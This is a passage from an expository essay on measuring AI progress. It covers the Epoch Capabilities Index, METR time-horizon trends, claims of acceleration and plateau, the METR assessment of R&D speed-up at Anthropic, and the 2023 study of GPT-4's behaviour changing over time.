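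That figure probably overstates the problem. The average paper has 31 results, and Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons. If each result had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse by luck, more than half of papers with 31 results would have at least one that did. The size of the gaps is more informative. In 38.5% of cases, replacing a method's reported score with the best score published for that method closed at least half of its gap to the best known method. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, a small dataset of linked web pages, every graph method scored below the best known result for a plain neural network that ignores the links.

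Published scores can even fall while methods stay the same. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, plotted twelve years of reported accuracy on ENZYMES, a protein dataset. Early graph neural networks often exceeded 60%, but papers from 2023 and 2024 sometimes report less than 30% for similar models. The newer papers often split the data differently or use poor training settings, such as stopping training too early. Comparisons within each paper look sound because it uses the same setup for all its methods. However, a detector run on the published scores would report a large regression.

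Ritzert found fewer outdated scores on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has a maintained leaderboard where researchers can look up earlier results. Language models may also help by building the missing baselines. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simple methods for physical and life science tasks on which researchers had reported deep learning results. These methods recovered a median of 95.5% of the deep models' advantage over a trivial predictor, and in 12 studies the median simple method did at least as well as the deep model.

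## The Epoch Capabilities Index: looking for a change of pace

The best-known recent claim that AI progress had stalled rested on almost no published scores, whereas the retrieval surveys drew on a decade of them. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training on text had plateaued. Commentators said AI was "hitting a wall", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that there was no wall.

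Most of the evidence came from the impressions of unnamed employees. They may well have been right about Orion, but one disappointing model is weak evidence about the field, and the same reports mentioned that developers were turning to reasoning models such as o1. To check the wider claim, an analyst needs one series of scores that runs from GPT-3 to the reasoning models. No single benchmark covers that range, because a test that GPT-3 could partly solve is too easy for o1. Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to solve this problem.

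### Joining many tests into one scale

The index assigns each model a latent ability, a single number that nobody observes directly but that an analyst can infer from the model's scores. Ho and colleagues use the logistic curve from the first section, with an ability *C* for each model *m*, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark *b*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

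A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If all the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is high, and scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a short range of ability.

The following example has two tests, both with a slope of 2. Test A has a difficulty of 1 and test B a difficulty of 3.

| Model | Ability | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
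| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 99.8% | 88.1% |

An analyst who starts with only the scores can use test A to place the first three models. Models 2 and 3 took both tests, so the analyst can use their scores to work out how hard test B is and how steep its curve is. The analyst can then use test B to place model 4, which test A can hardly distinguish from model 3. A harder test can therefore replace a saturated one on the same scale, and no model needs to take both tests except the ones that link them, here models 2 and 3.

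The real calculation does this for all benchmarks at once by finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has no built-in zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

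The employees were right about Orion on this scale. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-4.5 at 2.08, so the second gain was about a quarter smaller than the first, though they warn that the figures for early models are based on sparse data. But o1, which came out two months before GPT-4.5, was already at 2.26, and GPT-5 reached 2.61 that August. Pre-training may have been yielding less, but the best models were still improving.

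### Finding the bend

Whether progress sped up or slowed down is a question about the slope of the best scores over time. The usual method fits two straight lines that join at a breakpoint, and lets the data choose the date of the join, *τ*:

$$y = a + bt + d\,\max(0,\, t-\tau)$$

Before the join the line rises by *b* a year, and after it by *b* + *d*. The bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can copy the straight line by setting *d* to zero. Analysts therefore use a criterion that penalises extra parameters, such as the Bayesian information criterion:

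$$BIC = n\ln\!\left(\frac{RSS}{n}\right) + k\ln n$$

Here *n* is the number of data points, *RSS* is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line, and *k* is the number of parameters, which is 2 for the straight line and 4 for the bent one. The line with the lower value is preferred. With 15 models, the bend has to reduce the squared error by about 30% to offset the penalty for its two extra parameters, compared with 9% for 100 models.

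Epoch AI dates the break in the index to April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 points a year afterwards, a 90% increase in the rate. If this is right, the reports that AI progress had hit a wall appeared seven months after it sped up.

The size of the change is uncertain. Epoch extended the data back to December 2021 for this analysis and advises caution with scores from before 2023. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scores 118.6, with an interval of 104 to 122. Ho and colleagues found a ratio of 1.95 using only data from 2023 onwards, and about 1.7 when they included earlier models.

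The April 2024 date is also doubtful, because it falls five months before the first reasoning models, which most people regard as the cause of the acceleration. But two joined lines cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jump and then rise faster, the fitted bend will come before the jump. A newer Epoch AI analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The two lines meet around February 2024 when extended backwards, but that doesn't mean anything in particular happened then.

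Epoch's dating of one model may also have moved the bend. The scores published with the April finding include Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3, dated May 2024, which made it the best model of that spring. The newer data split it into two releases, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. The old entry had put the September score four months too early.

The newer comparison of 14 points with 6 also has a weakness, because the lower figure depends heavily on GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later the best non-reasoning model, Claude 3 Opus, was only 0.3 points higher. Non-reasoning models then gained 11 points over the following year. A straight line through all ten record-setting non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year, but without GPT-4 it rises by 10.7. Progress in non-reasoning models may therefore have sped up in 2024 as well, or GPT-4 may have been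 far above the trend for its time.

### How soon could anyone notice a doubling?

Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data, where they knew the true pace. They generated models whose ability grew by about 0.55 units a year until a set date and then faster, along with 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the abilities from the scores alone, fitted a bent line to the best models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

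With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling in pace within two to three months if every model sped up, and took somewhat longer if only a quarter did. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

This speed came with many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, the detector reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If a doubling had a one-in-ten chance of happening in some period, and the detector never missed one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues describe the method as ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for further study.

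The detector did not raise an alarm on the real data, because the measured ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2.

### Eight curves and four measures

A better way to check a curve is to see how well it predicts scores that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) does this for four measures of ability.

| Measure | Based on | First forecast made from data up to |
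|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | June 2024 |
| METR time horizon, as a logarithm | Length of tasks that models can complete | January 2024 |
| Combined mathematics index | Individual questions from several mathematics tests | September 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code | January 2025 |

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The first was a straight line, and the second a pair of independent lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The third was either a straight line or a line with a single break, whichever had the lower BIC. The other five were smooth curves that steepen at different rates: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The hyperbola is the most extreme because it reaches infinity at a finite date.

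The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff and measured its errors on later scores. They then added one observation, fitted the curve again and repeated this until the data ran out. They decided in advance to use errors over the next six months as the main measure, but also calculated errors for the next observation and for three, nine and twelve months. A curve that fits random variation in past data will usually do badly on this test.

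They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because developers now release models more often.

| Preparation | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Records | Each model that beat all earlier ones |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, repeated every day until a new record |
| Daily interpolated | Records joined by straight lines, with a value for every day |

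More frequent releases can look like faster progress even if nothing else changes. For example, a company whose models improve internally by exactly 12 points a year might release one at the start of each year for two years, then switch to monthly releases. Its best score to date, averaged over each day of the year, would be 0 in the first year, 12 in the second, 29.5 in the third and 41.5 in the fourth. The yearly gains would be 12, 17.5 and 12, so an analyst would see a burst of progress in the year when the company changed its schedule. Joining the record scores with straight lines gives averages of 6, 18, 30 and 42, which is a steady gain of 12 points a year.

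Interpolation does not remove all the effects of frequent releases. When more models are released, the record is more likely to belong to one whose score was raised by chance. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in Epoch's newer data, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. If errors of that size are independent, the highest score among ten equally good models will be, on average, about 2 points above the higher score of two, a difference equal to seven weeks of growth at the current pace.

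Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration under all four ways of preparing the data. Across these three, the pair of independent lines gave the best forecasts. They showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by growth two to three times as fast as for other models. Epoch also checked whether dropping single observations or blocks of data changed which curve came out best. On any one measure, several of the steepening curves did about as well as the two lines, so the evidence favours acceleration but doesn't establish whether it happened once or is still going on. Forecasts for the next few years depend almost entirely on which of these is true.

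WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers have not recently trained models for these conditions, which might explain the steady pace. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change.

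Epoch points out that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, or at all.

There are also very few independent data points. Epoch's newer list has only 23 record-setting models since 2023, ten without reasoning and thirteen with it, and successive six-month forecasts share most of their data. The winning pair of lines also had some benefit of hindsight, because Epoch chose which curves to compare after seeing the later scores, even though each forecast was made without them. In June 2024 no forecaster would have known to fit a separate line for reasoning models, because the first ones came out that September.

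Developers might also have trained their models for the particular benchmarks in the index. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing abilities estimated from benchmarks that major developers report with abilities estimated from benchmarks they don't. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about the level of the scores, but it doesn't test whether such training has increased over time, which would bend the trend line.

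### Does a point mean the same everywhere on the scale?

A more basic objection is that the index has no natural unit. Ho and colleagues concede that the meaning of a capability score of 3 is unclear. Raising a temperature from 10 to 20 degrees takes about as much heat as raising it from 20 to 30, but there is no similar guarantee that going from 130 to 140 on the index is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150. Ability scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years rank the models in the same order as scores of 1, 4, 9 and 16. If both scales describe the models equally well, then whether progress is steady or accelerating depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

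Multiplying every ability score by the same number, or adding a constant, does not change the ratio of two slopes. But the ratio does depend on the shape of the curve that links ability to benchmark scores. With the logistic curve, moving from 50% to 88% on test A in the example above takes the same gain in ability as moving from 88% to 98%. Ho and colleagues also tried a link in which scores rise in a straight line with ability until they reach 100%, which makes the second gain only about a quarter as large as the first. The two versions fitted the benchmark data about equally well, so the data cannot be used to determine which spacing is right.

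Errors can also distort the scale where one test replaces another. If noise lowered model 3's score on test A from 98.2% to 97.0%, it would appear to be 0.74 units above model 2 instead of 1. The fit would then make test B too steep, and model 4's lead over model 3 would shrink to 0.74 as well. An error of about one percentage point on a nearly saturated test would make all later progress look a quarter slower. The real index has many more overlapping scores, which average out much of this error. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, 95% of the resulting growth rates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later version of the index with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

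The best reply to the objection is to compare the index with a measure that has a unit. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues found that equal steps in ability multiply this time by roughly equal factors (*R*² = 0.85). The time horizon's growth also sped up in October 2024, by 40% according to Epoch. A stretched scale is unlikely to explain the index's acceleration if a measure in minutes and hours sped up at about the same time. Epoch's WeirdML index uses much the same logistic model and follows a straight line, so the method does not produce a bend in every series.

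This reply is better evidence that a speed-up happened than of how large it was. The estimated increase is 40% on one scale and 90% on the other, and both scales lean towards tasks with checkable answers.

### Judging the pace of research at one company

In 2026 METR used a slope of this kind to judge whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

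Different reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The lower end is well below the 95% interval because the interval covers chance variation within one analysis, not the choice of analysis. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave only the middle of that range in its summary, "around twice as quickly".

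The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Epoch's public data give a similar ratio. A line through the seven record-setting reasoning models up to October 2025 rises by 13 points a year, and a line through the six since then rises by 17. The difference is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence given how few models there are. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's assessment, is that the two indices diverge because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics.

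It is also unclear whether the AECI line changed slope or jumped, as with the reasoning models in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out and raise the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well.

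The unreleased models are useful evidence, but they can steepen the line artificially. A company finishes a model some time before releasing it. If the older models are dated by their release and some of the recent ones by internal tests, the recent scores appear earlier than they would if dated by release. Over a single year, dating the last model six weeks earlier raises the slope by about 13%, slightly more than the increase from 1.7 to 1.9.

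Even a reliable slope would not show why models improved faster, because a company can also speed up by buying more computing power or hiring more researchers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On that guess, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace of progress if the true ratio of new pace to old is 1.9, and about 0.3 times if it is 1.4.

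Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The AECI slope is prominent in the public version partly because Anthropic allowed METR to publish it.

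Whether the ratio is above or below 2 matters to Anthropic's risk reporting. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said publicly in August that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of 2. In a confidential version that METR read, the company called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The AECI estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a slope cannot show whether the company was above or below 2.

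## The METR time horizon: one series, two opposite readings

METR's time horizon is measured in minutes and hours, a natural unit that the Epoch index lacks, and unlike a percentage it has no built-in maximum. Analysts still read the series in opposite ways in early 2026. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same series might already be levelling off.

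### From task times to a horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

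METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *β* is 1, the model should solve 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

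The table shows some of the best models of their time. The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for an early version of Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
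|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Apr 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

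METR corrected an error in its fitting method in March 2026, after publishing the first five estimates, so small differences between rows mean little.

### How fast the horizon grows

The doubling time depends on the starting date and on the tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
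| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The shorter doubling times for recent models agree with the 40% speed-up that Epoch dates to October 2024. Epoch used horizons from the old tasks. The new tasks would probably give a larger speed-up, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes recent growth steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and therefore measure a slightly different trend. Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the two sets of models were mostly the same.

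Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for uncertain task times and failed human attempts, and its doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the doubling time if it multiplied every horizon by the same number. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. METR would have introduced such an error if it had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

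A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans might also not add the same difficulty for AI everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's logistic curve with a more flexible one and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and steady progress would look unusually fast while models moved through the easier range. But the best models passed through most of that range between early 2023 and late 2024, before the date of Epoch's break, so this effect is unlikely to explain the speed-up.

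*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the time horizon and the Epoch index may both have sped up in 2024 because of a common measurement artefact, since people choose benchmarks with current models in mind. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that progress sped up than it would be if they didn't share a bias.

### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues object that METR dismissed a levelling-off too quickly. METR's original paper had considered a logistic trend and put its inflection point, where growth stops getting faster and starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted such a curve to METR's 15 best models up to November 2025:

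$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *d* is a model's release date and *γ* is the ceiling that the time horizon approaches but never passes. The two *δ* parameters set how fast the curve rises and when. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

They also explain how growth could look exponential and then stop. Their second model multiplies the ability of the base language model by a factor for reasoning, and each follows an S-shaped curve. When gains from one breakthrough level off, gains from the next keep the total rising. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can look like a single exponential before flattening after the last one. In their fit, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Without another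 breakthrough of similar size, progress would then plateau.

They call continued exponential growth plausible, say that data alone cannot rule out either view, and aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. Their logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they concede that the comparison is unfair because they chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

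That choice strongly affects the fit. The logistic curve puts GPT-4 at about 16 seconds, when METR had measured 5.4 minutes on the old tasks. This error would be very large on a log scale, but in squared minutes it counts for less than a six-minute error on GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the fit, and the last one, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was only 18% above GPT-5.

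### Testing the curve on later models

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 90 to 110 minutes. Refitting the curve to the published horizons with the same inflection date gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes, or 3.5 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit. In December 2025, nearly seven weeks before the paper, METR published a time horizon of 289 minutes for the model on the old tasks. The interval around that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. It included the curve's prediction of about 170 minutes, so this result alone could not refute the curve. However, adding it to the fit moves the inflection point past the end of the data.

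METR added Opus 4.6 sixteen days after the paper appeared. The model's interval starts at 5.3 hours, well above a 3.5-hour ceiling. But the new tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at 5.4 hours, just inside the interval. Mythos Preview exceeded even the adjusted ceiling in May, with an interval that starts at 8.5 hours.

The two-part model stayed consistent with the data for longer, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. After the reasoning inflection in June, its reasoning and base factors can each at most double, so the horizon could rise at most fourfold, and only about twofold if base models had already levelled off. Checking this would require measuring horizons well above 16 hours, which METR's task set could not do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue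 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR's November update found some abilities still growing exponentially. That counts against a plateau from mid-2026, but without the new horizon estimates it does not rule out a slower rise.

### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

The failure of one fitted ceiling does not mean there is none. Far below the ceiling, a logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential. Writing *x* for *δ₁d* + *δ₂*, the matching exponential is *γeˣ*, and the ratio of the two is

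$$\frac{h}{\gamma e^{x}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{x}} = 1-\frac{h}{\gamma}$$

The logistic curve therefore falls short of its exponential by exactly the fraction *h*/*γ*. If the true ceiling were 71 hours, GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes would be 5% of it, and the exponential would have predicted 225 minutes. That 11-minute difference is small compared with METR's interval for GPT-5, which runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

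The analyst can't get *γ* from the shape of the early curve either. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part almost unchanged. METR gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic trend, since small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust Ge and colleagues' date, but it also means that a good exponential fit is not evidence against a ceiling ten or twenty times higher than the latest horizon.

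The table shows how far a series must run before a plateau is detectable. It assumes that the horizon doubles every four months at first, that a new record arrives every two months, and that there are three years of records by the inflection point. It also assumes that measured horizons scatter around the curve by about 35%, roughly as much as they do around METR's own trend line despite its *R*² of 0.98. The analyst tests, at the usual 5% significance level, whether the logarithms of the horizons bend away from a straight line.

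| Date of test | Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Chance of detecting the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months before the inflection point | 6% | 5% |
| 6 months before | 26% | 8% |
| At the inflection point | 50% | 24% |
| 6 months after | 74% | 76% |
| 8 months after | 80% | 90% |
| 12 months after | 89% | over 99% |

The 5% in the first row is just the false-alarm rate. The bend is hard to see even at the inflection point, partly because a straight line fitted to all the points tilts to fit part of it. The bend can't be detected reliably until the best model reaches about three quarters of the ceiling. These figures are optimistic, because they assume the analyst knows what shape of bend to look for. Ge and colleagues' last model came out five and a half months after their inflection date, so their evidence would have been borderline even if they had been right.

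### Running out of long tasks

By 2026 METR could no longer collect good data at the top of the series. The new task set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but according to Metavert only five take people 16 hours or longer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

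The fitted curve shows why. Suppose a model solves nearly all shorter tasks, *β* is 1, and five 32-hour tasks determine the model's horizon. Solving two of the five gives a horizon of 32 × 0.4/0.6 = 21 hours, and solving three gives 32 × 0.6/0.4 = 48 hours, so one extra success more than doubles the horizon. With fifty such tasks, going from 20 successes to 21 would raise the horizon by only 9%. If the model solved every task, the data would set no upper limit, and the horizon would depend on whatever constraint the analyst had built into the fit.

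The fitted curve also depends on the shorter tasks, which can distort it. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. A smooth curve that falls with task length cannot match both rates, so the fitted horizon is a compromise between the two groups.

The latest points therefore hardly constrain the trend. Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 5.3 hours. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it should be about 8.7 hours for Mythos Preview four and a half months later, and if it doubles every 89 days, about 15.5 hours. Both values are inside Mythos Preview's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, although the slower pace means 3.6-fold growth in a year and the faster one 17-fold.

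A lack of long tasks can produce a false plateau. If the only tasks left unsolved are faulty, better models will get the same horizon. A series of results reported as "at least 16 hours" would also look flat on a chart, whatever the models could do. A running best drawn through months without new measurements would look flat too. In mid-2026, METR's page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

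False accelerations are just as possible. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the old set had only 14 tasks in the range where the best models were improving in 2025, so one or two more successes could raise the horizon significantly. A developer could get those successes by training on similar problems, without improving the model at long tasks in general. METR also measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, so errors in those estimates could distort the trend. If the estimates were double the true times, a model with a true horizon of 10 hours could appear to have one near 20, and the chart would show an extra doubling as models reached those tasks. If the estimates were too low, progress would appear to slow.

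In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a best horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she called her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12 hours literally. That was a reasonable response, because the measurement was uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but pointed strongly upwards.

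### Longer tasks and less tidy ones

METR has responded partly by building longer tasks. In April 2026 it published early results from MirrorCode, in which agents completed coding tasks that would take people weeks, including reimplementing a 16,000-line program. In July it proposed an "expenditure horizon" to measure how well an agent can optimise something, using a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on a version of that contest and on information from Anthropic.

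The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, models did much worse on tasks where success required judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding such tasks to the old series could lower the newest horizons and create an apparent slowdown caused by the choice of tasks.

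The gap between tidy and untidy work may already be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the Epoch index to extrapolate METR's series to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's data on its own research work implied about 12 minutes. Part of this gap may come from the conversion between the two scales used in the extrapolation. Naam also discusses the objection that an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon. But he found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one, and a constant share of impossible tasks does not easily explain that.

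## GPT-4 in 2023 and later models: when a new version scores lower

Charts of the best score or the longest time horizon so far leave out any model that does worse than the one it replaces. Testers have to compare versions of a model directly to find these regressions. The best-known comparison dates from July 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March.

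*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered developers, using the same tasks for both. In one task, the model had to think step by step and decide whether a number is prime. Its accuracy over 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. In another, it had to write code for 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The share of answers that the site's automatic judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%. The press focused on the prime-number result, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

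Later that month, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would get full marks on this test, even if it couldn't tell primes from other numbers. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They argued that GPT-4 had only changed its default guess. The code result had a similar flaw. The judge rejected the June version's code because it had formatting marks around it, and nobody had checked whether the code inside was correct.

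Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Capabilities come mostly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat often. Developers regularly adjust behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning, so a model may stop showing an ability it still has. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability.

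### What the longer version of the paper found

Chen and colleagues later published a longer version with more tests. Accuracies on its mixed test of primes and composites were 84% and 51%, as Cacioli (2026) notes in *Beyond the Mean*.

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only (first version of the paper) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, asked to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
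| Counting "happy" numbers, not asked to | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Code as submitted | 52% | 10% |
| Code with the extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
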